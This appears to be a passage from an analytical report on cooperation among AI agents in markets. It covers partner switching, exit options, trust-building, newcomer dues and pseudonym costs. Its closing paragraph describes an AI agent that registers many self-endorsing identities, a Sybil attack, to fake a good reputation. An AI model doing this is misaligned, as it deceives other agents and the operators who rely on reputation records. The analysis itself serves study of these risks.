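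When links change much faster than strategies, the number of links of each type settles in proportion to how often agents with those strategies would meet at random, divided by how easily the links break. In the donation game, cooperation can therefore hold only if CD links break more than b/(b − c) times as readily as CC links. This factor is 2 when b/c = 2, and 1.25 when b/c = 5. With the eightfold difference from the example above, cooperators need a starting share of only 14 percent, compared with 37 percent in active linking, because agents that part cannot keep adding links to the point where nearly everyone is connected.

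Wu and colleagues study a game in which two defectors also earn something from each other. They find that cooperators benefit when links between defectors break easily. They call this counterintuitive because breaking those links frees defectors to look for new cooperators to exploit. In the averaged game, cooperators benefit because defectors earn less from each other when their links are short-lived. The simulations match this calculation well when selection is strong, but when it is weak, cooperation sometimes succeeds where the calculation predicts failure.

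### How fast links must change

The averaging is exact only if links change infinitely faster than strategies. Pacheco and colleagues tested slower links by starting from a complete graph with 50 percent cooperators and recording how often cooperators took over. The results matched the changed game when links were fast enough and the original dilemma when links were slow enough. They differed clearly from both only when one process was between 10 and 100 times as fast as the other. It is unclear which process was faster in that range, because the ratio is written one way in the paper's text and the opposite way in a figure caption. Under either version, the changed game approximates the results well once links change more than 100 times as fast as strategies.

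The buying agent that changes supplier after every purchase makes 3,000 partner changes per strategy revision, which easily meets this standard. The agent that changes supplier daily makes 30, which meets it on only one of the two readings. But the faster agent leaves good and bad suppliers equally soon, so unless it remembers which suppliers cheated it and avoids them, all its values of φ are equal and the dilemma is unchanged.

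Santos and colleagues studied less extreme speeds in simulations of 1,000 agents. Each agent tries to replace any partner that defects. If only one side is trying to end the link, the agent with the higher payoff is more likely to decide whether it stays. An agent that rewires links to a random neighbor of the partner it dropped. Santos and colleagues reason that this is a sensible place to look because the dropped defector was also trying to link to cooperators.

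W is the ratio of the two time scales, and a higher W means that links change faster relative to strategies. With an average of 30 neighbors and b/c = 2, cooperators died out at low W and took over above a critical value of about 4. On a fixed graph of the same degree, the rule b/c > k would require b/c above 30.

The critical W rises with the number of neighbors, because there are more links to rewire. It also rises with the strength of selection, which was mild in the main simulations. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a defector comparing itself with a typical cooperator would still copy the cooperator about 46 percent of the time. Selection would be stronger if operators nearly always installed the top earner's model, and protecting cooperators would then require faster rewiring.

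The temptation to defect matters in a similar way. Santos and colleagues held W at 2 and raised what a defector earns from a cooperator, while lowering what the cooperator receives by the same amount. The population went from full cooperation to full defection around a critical level of temptation, which was higher when selection was weaker.

A W of 4 means four link events for every strategy event across the whole population, so any single link is reviewed much less often. With 1,000 agents and 30 neighbors each, there are 15,000 links. If each link event examines one link, about 4,000 links are reviewed in the time every agent has one chance to revise its strategy. An average link is therefore reviewed about once for every four chances each agent has to revise, and many reviews change nothing. Copying among neighbors still has time to affect which strategies are next to each other. The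 result is good evidence that selective rewiring helps cooperators on a graph, but the rewiring is much too slow for the population to be treated as well mixed.

In these simulations, the few cooperators that survived near the critical W attracted many links and became hubs, and the number of neighbors varied more from agent to agent than at any other speed. At higher speeds, more cooperators survived and competed for the same links, so the differences shrank. A well-mixed calculation with only one payoff for each strategy would leave out the hubs near the critical W, where they matter most to the outcome.

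### Defectors switch too

If defectors respond faster than cooperators, they may find new victims before the old ones can leave. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, tested this by giving each agent its own willingness to switch partners, from 0 (never tries) to 1 (tries whenever dissatisfied). They otherwise used the model of Santos and colleagues, with an average of 30 neighbors per agent.

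Van Segbroeck and colleagues first fixed how willing cooperators and defectors were to switch partners, with W at 2.5. Cooperation did better when defectors were slower to switch than cooperators, and worse when cooperators were slower. But even when cooperators never tried to switch and defectors always did, cooperation did better than on a static network. The researchers attribute this to defectors making the network uneven as they switch partners, which favors cooperators. Defectors are also dissatisfied with one another, and the links they drop can end up with someone else.

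In further simulations, agents copied a neighbor's willingness to switch along with its strategy. Willingness hardly changed when the temptation to defect was low, because cooperators soon took over and were satisfied with their links. At moderate temptation, where neither strategy had a clear advantage, evolution favored cooperators and defectors that reacted quickly, which Van Segbroeck and colleagues describe as an arms race. Quick defectors had an advantage at every level of temptation, but this advantage weakened as temptation rose and defectors came to dominate.

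Two cooperators can both be satisfied with their link, but a defector's partner always wants to leave, even if that partner also defects. Defectors therefore keep switching after cooperators have settled down. This makes it harder to infer cooperation from how often agents change partners. A high average switching rate in an agent marketplace could mean that buyers quickly drop bad suppliers, or that many agents are defectors looking for new partners.

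An agent can also respond differently to different bad partners, for example by leaving some at once and giving others more time. *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*, a review of active linking, reports that cooperation increases overall as the number of ways to respond grows. That finding covers more varied responses than the example, which has two fixed breaking rates, one for CC links and one for CD links.

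### Who copies whom

Rewiring gives cooperators more neighbors, which can help or hurt them depending on which of two linked agents copies the other. *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (Takesue, 2017) compared three rules for this in simulations of 1,000 agents with eight neighbors on average. Under the first, a randomly chosen agent may copy a random neighbor. Under the second, the neighbor may copy the agent. The third picks a random link and then randomly decides which of its two agents may copy the other. All three make copying more likely when the agent being copied earns more.

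In these simulations, agents could rewire only the links between two defectors. One defector dropped the other and linked to a random agent. An earlier model, *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, uses a similar rule on the grounds that each defector would rather have a cooperator to exploit. Cooperators never lose a link under such a rule and sometimes gain one, so they accumulate neighbors.

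Without rewiring, the three rules gave the same results. With it, they diverged:

| Who may copy whom | Effect of more frequent rewiring |
|---|---|
| Chosen agent copies a neighbor | Raises cooperation |
| Neighbor copies the chosen agent | Can help a little at low temptation, then lowers cooperation; no help at higher temptation |
| Random direction along a random link | Raises cooperation, but at higher temptation extremely frequent rewiring lowers it |

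The simulation is more likely to pick a neighbor that has many neighbors of its own. Under the first rule in the table, this gives well-connected cooperators more chances to pass on their strategy. When neighbors copy the chosen agent instead, it gives those cooperators more chances to abandon their strategy. Takesue confirmed this explanation by making payoffs irrelevant. Cooperation still took over when agents copied their neighbors and was still at a disadvantage when neighbors copied them, and neither strategy had an advantage when the direction of copying was random.

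Santos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both let a randomly chosen agent copy a neighbor, which favors the strategies of widely connected agents, so some of the cooperation in their simulations may come from this bias and not from higher payoffs. The active-linking calculation avoids the bias by drawing both agents from the whole population, regardless of how many partners they have. Among software agents, the direction of the bias would depend on who starts the change. If an operator looks at the agents its own agent deals with and installs the model that one of them uses, widely connected agents spread their strategies. If a random supplier persuades one of its clients to adopt its software, widely connected agents are the most likely to be persuaded.

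### One-sided and mutual links

Most of these models let an agent create a link without the new partner's consent. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018) is perhaps the clearest case. In its main model, only the cooperator can end a link between a cooperator and a defector, and the cooperator then links to a random agent, which cannot refuse. The simulation stops when no such mixed links remain, and by then the network has split into separate groups of cooperators and defectors. Because defectors cannot end links, cooperators have the kind of built-in advantage that Perc and Szolnoki caution against, although Lee and colleagues also study a version in which links between defectors change.

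*Information-based matching explains the diversity of cooperation among different populations* (2022) objects that choosing a partner usually requires the consent of both sides, as in marriage. Active linking is closer to this than the rewiring models are, because a link forms at a rate equal to the product of both agents' propensities to form links. But a cooperator has the same propensity toward everyone, so it never turns down defectors in particular.

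To add refusals, suppose all links in the worked example break at the same low rate, 0.1, and cooperators refuse seven out of eight links with defectors. CD links then form at rate 0.02 instead of 0.16, and φ_CD is 0.02/0.12 = 0.167, as before. Refusing seven out of eight links with defectors therefore has the same effect on average payoffs as accepting them all and leaving eight times as quickly. However, cooperators need information about strangers to refuse them, which they don't need in order to leave.

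Requiring mutual consent for a new link does not always change the result. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (2016) compares agents that rewire only nearby with agents that rewire across the whole network, and reports the same results whether one or both sides must agree. Cooperators that searched globally did best when partner switching was fast and the cost of cooperating was low relative to its benefit.

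New partners may not be a random sample of the population either. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by active information spreading* (2019), agents can recommend themselves to others who are looking for a partner. An agent that responds to these recommendations may be more or less likely to find a defector than if it chose at random. Software can promote itself with little effort. If defectors did this more than cooperators, agents that left one defector would often find another.

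*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, a study of agents that can choose and refuse partners, notes that either cooperators or defectors may benefit, depending on the selection rules and the penalties for rejected offers. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, cooperation emerged faster and more often with choice and refusal than when every agent had to play every other. A software agent may face almost no penalty for a rejected request. If defectors in the example with refusals therefore asked eight times as often, the formation rate of CD links would rise back to 0.16. Cooperators would then be linked to defectors as much of the time as to one another, and the original dilemma would return.

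## The case for modeling pairs that can leave

In active linking, each kind of link has a fixed average lifetime. In a market, an agent usually decides whether to stay with a partner based on what that partner has just done. In the third view, models of pairs center on this decision.

### The exit option and the matching pool

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that ordinary repeated games do not describe societies in which people can cheat a partner and then escape. In their model, either player can end a relationship and start another with a random stranger, who learns nothing about the player's past. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, use a simplified version in which each round has three steps:

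1. Every pair plays one prisoner's dilemma.
2. Each agent decides whether to stay, and the pair ends if either agent leaves. Some pairs also end by chance, as when an operator shuts an agent down.
3. All agents without a partner enter the matching pool and form new pairs at random before the next round.

If chance alone ends a pair, with a probability of 5 percent after each round, the pair lasts 20 rounds on average.

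Defectors are more common in the pool of unpaired agents than in the population as a whole. Cooperators that have found each other stay paired, while agents that defect or meet defectors keep returning to the pool.

Strangers have no record in this model, so an agent gains little by changing its name. The model gives each agent one partner at a time, whereas a software agent may have dozens. The model can still describe each partnership separately if the agent judges each partner only by how that partner has treated it.

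### How exit helps both victims and defectors

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and pairs last 20 rounds on average. If nobody can leave, a cooperator can respond to defection only by defecting too. For example, a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A defector paired with this player earns 3 in the first round and nothing in the other 19, an average of 0.15 per round. The Tit-for-Tat player loses 1 and then earns nothing for 19 rounds, in which it could have earned 2 per round with another cooperator.

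When agents can leave, the victim still loses 1 but can look for a better partner at once. The defector escapes retaliation and can look for another victim. If nearly everyone else cooperates, the defector earns 3 in every round, which is 20 times what it earned when it could not leave and more than the 2 that cooperators earn from each other. An agent that defects once on each partner and then leaves is a roving defector.

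Defectors gain less from moving between partners as they become more common, because they then meet mostly other defectors in the pool. The net effect of letting agents leave their partners therefore depends on how common defectors already are.

### A stable mixture of cooperators and defectors

An agent playing Out-for-Tat leaves a partner who defects and stays with one who cooperates. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo studied this kind of response in 2010 under the name "conditional dissociation". *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) reports that research on the idea found that Out-for-Tat helps cooperation and defection coexist. The research also found that some other strategies dominate Tit-for-Tat once partners can leave.

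In Zhang and colleagues' own model, everyone follows Out-for-Tat, including defectors. Only pairs of cooperators last beyond one round, and they last L rounds on average. Cooperation can persist if

L > [(b + c)/(b − c)]²,

a condition that *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* credits to Křivan and Cressman. Cooperative pairs must last more than 4 rounds if b/c = 3 and more than 9 if b/c = 2.

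With b = 3, c = 1 and L = 6, a population that starts with more than about 18 percent cooperators settles at 82 percent. Between those levels, cooperators earn more than defectors and become more common. Above 82 percent, defectors find cooperators to exploit so easily that they earn more and become more common instead. Below 18 percent, cooperators meet one another too rarely to recover what they lose to defectors.

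Blind switching reduces L. The buying agent that changes supplier after every purchase has L = 1, so cooperation fails at any b/c. The agent that makes 100 purchases from each supplier is well above the minimum. Mistakes also shorten partnerships. Pairs that would otherwise last 20 rounds last only about 11 if each cooperator fails to deliver in 2 percent of rounds and its partner treats every failure as defection.

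Zhang and colleagues also tested the exit option on 264 students in Beijing, with payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. One group could not leave their partners, although one pair in six was split up at random after each round. A second group played under the same rules but could also choose to leave, and a third group received new partners every round.

| Partner rule | Cooperation over 60 rounds | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
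|---|---|---|---|
| No option to leave | 72% | 64% | 80% |
| Option to leave | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% |

Cooperation was steady with the exit option, as the model predicts, but it was well below 82 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to students who did not leave defectors. Students chose to keep a cooperating partner 92 percent of the time, but they also chose to keep a defecting one 53 percent of the time.

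Students cooperated less when they could leave than when they could not. This fits the theory, because in fixed pairs of this length Tit-for-Tat can spread to the whole population from any starting share above 10 percent, while the exit model never goes above 82 percent. Letting agents leave partnerships that already work can therefore reduce cooperation. But in an open market of AI agents, where nobody can force agents to stay together, the alternative to selective exit may be constant reshuffling, which produced the least cooperation.

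### The effect of a small switching delay

These models let an agent that leaves find a new partner before the next round. The working-paper version of *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) states that agents lose nothing by waiting to play again. The calculation below, which is an illustration and not a published result, adds a loss from waiting. With no delay and L = 6, it gives the same 82 percent as Zhang and colleagues' model.

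Let p be the cooperators' share of the matching pool and let d be the switching delay, the number of rounds an agent loses each time it changes partner. Cooperators use Out-for-Tat, and defectors rove.

A cooperator coming out of the pool meets another cooperator with probability p and earns b − c for L rounds. Otherwise it meets a defector, loses c and leaves after one round. Dividing its expected earnings by the expected time, including the delay, gives its average payoff per round:

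[pL(b − c) − (1 − p)c] / [pL + (1 − p) + d].

A roving defector earns b from a cooperator and nothing from another defector, and leaves after one round either way. Its average payoff per round is

pb / (1 + d).

With b = 3, c = 1, L = 20 and no delay, the two payoffs are equal at p = 0.027 and p = 0.639. These correspond to populations with about 4 percent and 96 percent cooperators. Cooperators' share of the whole population is higher than their share of the pool because their partnerships last longer. At p = 0.639, a cooperator's partnership lasts about 13 rounds on average, and a defector's lasts one. The lower value of p is an unstable threshold, below which defection takes over. From any starting point above it, the population approaches the stable mixture at the higher value.

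Defectors make up only 4 percent of this mixture but 36 percent of the pool, so a cooperator looking for a new partner would meet a defector more than a third of the time. Anyone who judged the market by a directory of agents seeking work would greatly overestimate how common defection is.

A short delay changes the mixture:

| Switching delay (d), in rounds | Cooperators in the pool | Cooperators in the population |
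|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 99.8% |
| More than 0.54 | 100% | 100% |

The last row follows from comparing payoffs when nearly everyone cooperates. A cooperator then earns L(b − c)/(L + d) per round and a roving defector earns b/(1 + d). The cooperator earns more if

d > Lc / [L(b − c) − b],

which is 20/37, or about 0.54 rounds. Such a small delay is enough because the defector pays for it after every round of play and the cooperator only once in 20. The delay needed is longer when cooperation is less valuable: 1.1 rounds at b = 2 and 2.4 rounds at b = 1.5.

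A delay does little to start cooperation. The unstable threshold remains at 3 to 4 percent for any delay up to one round. Delays longer than necessary also waste cooperators' time. When everyone cooperates, each agent earns 1.95 per round with a delay of 0.54 and 1.82 with a delay of 2.

For AI agents, these results suggest that removing even a short delay in changing partners could matter a great deal. A half-round delay might come from a credential check or a short wait before a new supplier accepts its first order. The delay would have less effect on an operator that could cheaply start another copy of its agent while the first one waited. A fee for every change of partner would avoid this problem and, unlike newcomer dues, would also apply to agents with established identities. With no delay, the fee would have to exceed cL/(L − 1), or about 1.05 in the example, to make roving unprofitable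 when nearly everyone cooperates.

### Building trust with a new partner

If nothing delays switching, agents can impose a similar loss on those who switch by withholding cooperation from strangers. Graser and colleagues explain why universal cooperation requires some such loss. If all agents cooperated with every new partner from the first round, an agent that defected and switched partners every round would earn b each time, while the others would earn at most b − c. So no equilibrium can have everyone cooperating from the start, however long partnerships might last.

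Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that when all agents follow the same strategy, cooperation requires an initial trust-building period. Both partners defect for a set number of rounds but stay together, then begin to cooperate. Graser and colleagues note that staying together builds trust in this period because an agent who stays gives up the chance to look elsewhere.

If every new pair defects once and then cooperates, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 95 percent chance of surviving each round, agents earn 1.9 per round on average. An agent that also defected in the second round and then left would earn only about 1.5 per round, because it would earn nothing in the first round with each new partner. That lost round works much like a one-round delay in switching partners.

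One round is not always enough. With c = 1 and a probability δ that chance does not separate a pair after a round, Graser and colleagues (2024) show that T rounds of trust-building are sufficient if

b ≥ (1 − δ^(T+1)) / (δ − δ^(T+1)).

For partnerships that last 20 rounds on average, this gives:

| b/c | Trust-building rounds needed | Share of all rounds with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95% |
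| 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 86% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 74% |

Agents therefore lose more to trust-building when cooperation is less valuable. They would also lose more if partnerships often ended for reasons unrelated to conduct, because they would have to build trust again with each new partner. Agents in a marketplace where operators frequently replaced or moved them could lose much of the benefit of cooperation this way.

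Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also found an equilibrium in which agents follow different strategies, some of which cooperate earlier. In a later version of the game with continuous actions, Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2010), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms*, found an evolutionarily robust mixture of a cooperative strategy and short-sighted defection. These results resemble the stable mixture in the delay calculation, where cooperators trust strangers immediately and accept some losses to defectors.

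Even weak information about strangers can shorten trust-building. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can give their partner a letter whose contents nobody can verify. The letter's existence alone reduces the number of trust-building rounds in equilibrium. This could help AI agents that can show an earlier partnership existed but not how well it went.

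### Why leaving creates assortment

Graser and colleagues found in simulations that the option to leave increased cooperation, although the need to build trust suggests it should do the reverse. They represented strategies as finite state automata, simple programs whose next move depends on their current state and the partner's last action. Mutation could produce any such program, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which strategies would compete. In one set of simulations the programs could only cooperate or defect, and in the other they could also leave after the first round.

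Each population had 100 agents, and a pair played about 20 rounds for every selection or mutation event that affected it. Graser and colleagues varied b/c from 1 to 6 and the chance of a pair surviving each round from 1 to 95 percent. Averaged over these settings, cooperation was 42 percent higher with the option to leave, and it was not lower in any setting. They caution that the exact figure depends on the range of b/c they chose.

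The option to leave gives populations another way out of universal defection. Where everyone always defects, an agent that defects and leaves immediately earns no less than the others, so its strategy can spread by chance. If that strategy takes over, agents do better if they defect once, stay, and then cooperate with any partner that also stayed. Everyone else leaves, so two such agents can recognize each other when both stay. This works however short partnerships are likely to be, whereas the comparable route without exit requires partnerships that last long enough.

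Letting agents leave also makes some cooperative populations harder for defectors to invade. Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. If a partner defects after the first round, one strategy stays and defects from then on, and the other leaves. The table shows payoffs calculated with their formula for populations that mix one of these strategies with agents that always defect and never leave. The calculations use b = 3, c = 1 and an 80 percent chance of a pair surviving each round. Each cell gives the average payoff per round for cooperators, then for defectors.

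| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators punish by defecting | Cooperators punish by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1.60 and 0.48 | 1.60 and 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.72 and 0.24 | 1.06 and 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.02 and 0.05 | 0.31 and 0.09 |

When defectors are rare, staying and defecting in return punishes a defector more than leaving does, because it keeps the defector with a partner it can no longer exploit. Leaving sends the defector back to the pool, where it could exploit nearly anyone. When defectors are common, leaving helps cooperators more than defecting in return does. If only 10 percent of agents are cooperators, those that respond to defection by leaving earn more than defectors, while those that stay and defect earn less than defectors.

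The reason is that leaving creates assortment. If nobody leaves, cooperators and defectors spend equal shares of their time with cooperators. If cooperators leave defectors and half the population cooperates, cooperators spend 74 percent of their rounds with other cooperators, while defectors spend only 26 percent of theirs with cooperators. As in active linking, this difference requires no information about strangers and does not depend on agents copying their neighbors.

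Part of the advantage in the table comes from defectors that stay with one another. A lasting pair of defectors stays out of the pool, which makes the pool safer for everyone else. If defectors left each other after two rounds, cooperators that punish by leaving would have to make up about 17 percent of the population before they could start spreading, compared with 5 percent when defectors stay. Easy switching makes it more practical for defectors to leave each other, so the table may be too favorable to cooperation among software agents.

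Different starting conditions may help explain why exit raised cooperation in the simulations but lowered it among the Beijing students. The simulated populations repeatedly collapsed into universal defection, and exit raised their long-run average cooperation by helping them recover faster. The students in fixed pairs cooperated 64 percent of the time from the beginning, so they had no such collapse to recover from. Exit may therefore be more useful in a market where defection is already common than in one where most agents cooperate.

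### What learning agents do with strangers

The models above either assign agents a rule or let successful rules spread. Two simulation studies examined whether agents can learn from their own rewards when to leave a partner. Both used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. In both, 20 agents played 20-round episodes.

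Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one agent defected, it earned 5 and its partner earned 0. Defecting therefore gained an agent 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas in the donation game the gain is the same against both.

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let agents see their partner's last move, even if it was made against someone else. Before each round, either agent in a pair could leave, and the simulation randomly rematched everyone without a partner.

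The agents first learned to defect and switched partners most of the time. Many then learned Out-for-Tat or learned to stay whatever their partner did. Cooperation became more rewarding, and agents began to use Tit-for-Tat or to cooperate unconditionally. After 100,000 episodes nearly 80 percent of agents cooperated, and cooperation leveled off at about 85 percent in longer runs. The share of agents changing partners fell to about 20 percent per round, and agents that always defected made most of the late decisions to leave. In a control simulation with random partners every round, agents quickly learned to defect.

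Leung and Turrini also ran a version that forced every agent to use Out-for-Tat. Cooperation rose faster but again ended at just over 80 percent, so agents that had to learn when to leave ended up cooperating about as much as agents with the rule built in.

These agents could see a new partner's last move, an advantage that anonymous strangers would lack. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this advantage. Its agents knew nothing about a new partner in the first round and afterward saw only that partner's moves against them. Each agent could learn one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

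Within about 100 episodes, agents learned to defect on strangers. Most also learned one of two responses to that first round. Some stayed whatever their partner had done, which gave the partnership a chance to become cooperative. Others left if the partner had cooperated, so that they could look for another victim before the one they had exploited retaliated. The agents discovered this second strategy, called roving defection, without any prompting.

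Most agents eventually learned to cooperate unconditionally or play Tit-for-Tat in later rounds, and either to leave defectors or to stay whatever their partner did. Cooperation reached about 75 percent after 5 million episodes, with about 25 percent of agents changing partners per round. The agents had learned to build trust through what Russell and colleagues call a "hazing period". Removing the record of a stranger's last move therefore reduced cooperation only moderately, but agents took much longer to learn to cooperate.

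In theory, one reason cooperation did not go higher may be that one round of trust-building is not quite enough to make roving from partner to partner unprofitable. With these payoffs, a pair that defects once and then cooperates for 19 rounds earns an average of 2.9 per agent per round. An agent that defects for two rounds and then leaves, with a partner that cooperates in the second, earns 1 and then 5, an average of 3.

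Two rounds of defection would be enough, because the roving agent would then earn 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3, compared with 2.8 for agents that stayed and cooperated. When Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate policy for the second round, most learned to defect in the first two rounds and cooperate afterward. Yet cooperation fell to about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. The extra round of defection accounts for some of the decline. They also attribute it to frequent switching and the larger number of possible strategies, which made it harder to learn which ones did well in the long run.

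These agents needed so much training that the results have limited bearing on agents that learn on the job. Each agent played five million episodes, or 100 million rounds, which would take the buying agent about 2,700 years at 100 purchases a day. Even the easier version, with 100,000 episodes, would take it 55 years. Real agents could behave this way only if they learned much faster, pooled experience from many copies, or acquired their habits toward strangers before deployment.

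## The case that cheap identity change is the main problem

The pair models need no records of strangers because partners can stay together long enough to judge each other directly. Many software jobs are too short for that. A buyer that needs one document translated may never use the supplier again, so it has to rely on earlier customers' reports. Those reports help only if the supplier still uses the same name.

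Supporters of the fourth view argue that selective switching fails in such markets when agents can change names freely. In the active-linking example with refusals, cooperation held because cooperators refused most links with defectors. If each defector approaches under a new name, cooperators cannot tell it from an honest newcomer. If they accept newcomers, they link with defectors as readily as with one another. Cooperators can avoid this only by treating unknown names worse than known ones, which also hurts honest newcomers.

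### A model with free names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how large that harm has to be. In their model, new players replace a fraction α of the players after each period, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Players meet at random and play a game with the payoffs of the donation game at b = 2 and c = 1. Each player can see the full public history of its partner's current name. At the start of any period, a player can freely take a new name, and nobody can then distinguish it from a real newcomer.

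If names are permanent, a simple rule sustains full cooperation. Players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A player that defects gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next period, when its partner withholds help. The rule fails if players can get new names for free, because the defector returns as a newcomer and receives help.

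Players could instead punish collectively, with everyone defecting forever after a single defection, which would make names irrelevant. But in Friedman and Resnick's model, players sometimes make mistakes, such as losing a network connection in a way that looks like bad conduct. Under this rule, one mistake ends cooperation for good, and in a large population somebody makes one in almost every period.

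Newcomer dues still work when players make such mistakes. In Friedman and Resnick's version, two veterans in good standing cooperate, and so do two newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran defects part of the time. Veterans have no reason to cheat and change their names, because other veterans would then treat them as newcomers. If players stay for 10 periods on average, veterans need to defect on newcomers about 58 percent of the time. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. Here α is 0.1, so players earn about 95 percent of what they would if everyone always cooperated.

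In practice, newcomers' dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's check to clear. Among traders of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better if the population is large relative to the error rate and players stay for more than about three periods on average. The proof has two main steps.

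1. Veterans must on average expect to earn enough more than newcomers that losing their standing costs more than the 1 unit they gain by defecting. Otherwise some player would defect and return under a new name.

2. Veterans create this gap at the lowest cost by defecting on newcomers. Each such defection takes 2 from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, so it widens the gap by 3 while reducing total payoffs by only 1. If two newcomers defect on each other, total payoffs fall by 2 and no veteran gains anything.

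The trust-building rounds in the pair models are closer to the second, more wasteful arrangement, since both partners give up cooperation.

Charging dues only after a period in which somebody defected would spare honest newcomers in a small group, but in a large one, mistakes would trigger dues in nearly every period. Setting dues according to the total number of defections does not help much either, because one player's decision hardly changes the total.

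### What dues cost short-lived agents

This example uses b = 3, c = 1 and a simpler form of dues, in which a newcomer earns nothing for its first n rounds. A defector that discards its name after each defection earns 3 once every 1 + n rounds, or an average of 3/(1 + n) per round. An established cooperator earns 2 per round. Without dues the defector earns more, but one round of dues is enough to reverse this, because it lowers the defector's average to 1.5.

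An honest agent loses 2 percent of its earnings to that round if it lives for 50 rounds and 20 percent if it lives for 5. At b = 1.5, even two rounds of dues only make the two strategies equally profitable, and the honest agent then loses 4 percent of its earnings over 50 rounds or 40 percent over 5.

Dues that benefit veterans waste less. Applying Friedman and Resnick's reasoning to b = 3 and c = 1 gives a loss to the whole population of α/(3 − 2α), which is 0.7 percent for average lives of 50 rounds and 7.7 percent for lives of 5. The loss still grows as agents' lives get shorter. Using a different model, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) similarly found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* that penalizing all newcomers significantly reduced a file-sharing system's performance only when many users were joining and leaving.

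The share of interactions an agent loses by starting a new record depends on how many it has under one name, not on how many days it keeps that name. If the buying agent had to start a new record with each strategy, it would lose only one of the 3,000 purchases it makes per strategy. If an operator starts an instance for a single task, uses it for five purchases and then deletes it, that instance would lose one of the five.

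Dues also cannot stop a short-lived instance from defecting in its last round. Friedman and Resnick assume that players do not know when they will leave, but the operator of the five-purchase instance does. With one round of dues, the instance earns 8 if it cooperates in the other four rounds and 9 if it defects in the last one. No one can punish it after that round, so to deter this, its record would have to affect something that outlasts it, such as its operator's other agents.

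### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated users who learn which strategies earn higher payoffs. In each round, every user requests one file and receives one request. Getting a file adds 7 to a user's payoff, and providing one subtracts 1. At the start, a third of users always provide files, a third never do, and a third use a rule called Reciprocative, which favors users who have given a lot relative to what they have taken.

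In the whitewashing simulations, users who never provided files changed their names after every transaction. The outcome depended on how Reciprocative users treated strangers:

| Policy toward strangers | Users share their records | Users know only their own dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| Never help | Works | Fails |
| Help in proportion to what recent strangers gave | Works unless turnover is very high | Much better than never helping |

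Refusing all strangers fails with private records because two Reciprocative users refuse each other when they first meet, and then hold the refusal against each other. With shared records, each can see that the other has helped someone else. Even then, the policy failed in simulations that began without any users who always helped, because nobody helped first.

The adaptive policy in the last row helps strangers more often when recent strangers have been generous. It seems to avoid much of the loss that Friedman and Resnick call unavoidable. This is compatible with their proof, which concerns large populations in which players take any opportunity to profit. The simulations used 100 users by default, who learned gradually from their own results and those of users they met. Software that can quickly test whether a market currently trusts strangers would be more like the players in the proof.

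### One party posing as many

Dues work only if newcomers give them to another party. A party that controls many names can have them trade with one another to build up records before it needs them. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Douceur (2002) introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack*.

Douceur considered computers that know one another only through messages. Without an authority to vouch for them, two names can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. He proved four limits on such tests:

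- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, a party can reuse the same resources for each one and create any number of names.
- If a new name needs q existing names to vouch for it, a party that already has q false names can add as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can gain one name for every q of them. With 600 participants and q = 20, that makes 30 names.

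He concluded that large systems cannot prevent the attack without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. Assuming equal resources is at least as unrealistic for operators of AI agents, who differ widely in computing power and can rent more by the hour.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent might discover this attack by itself. The agent looks for a way to raise its reputation and registers many identities, which endorse one another and build clean histories. Another agent that checks the records then sees what looks like a popular supplier with many independent customers.

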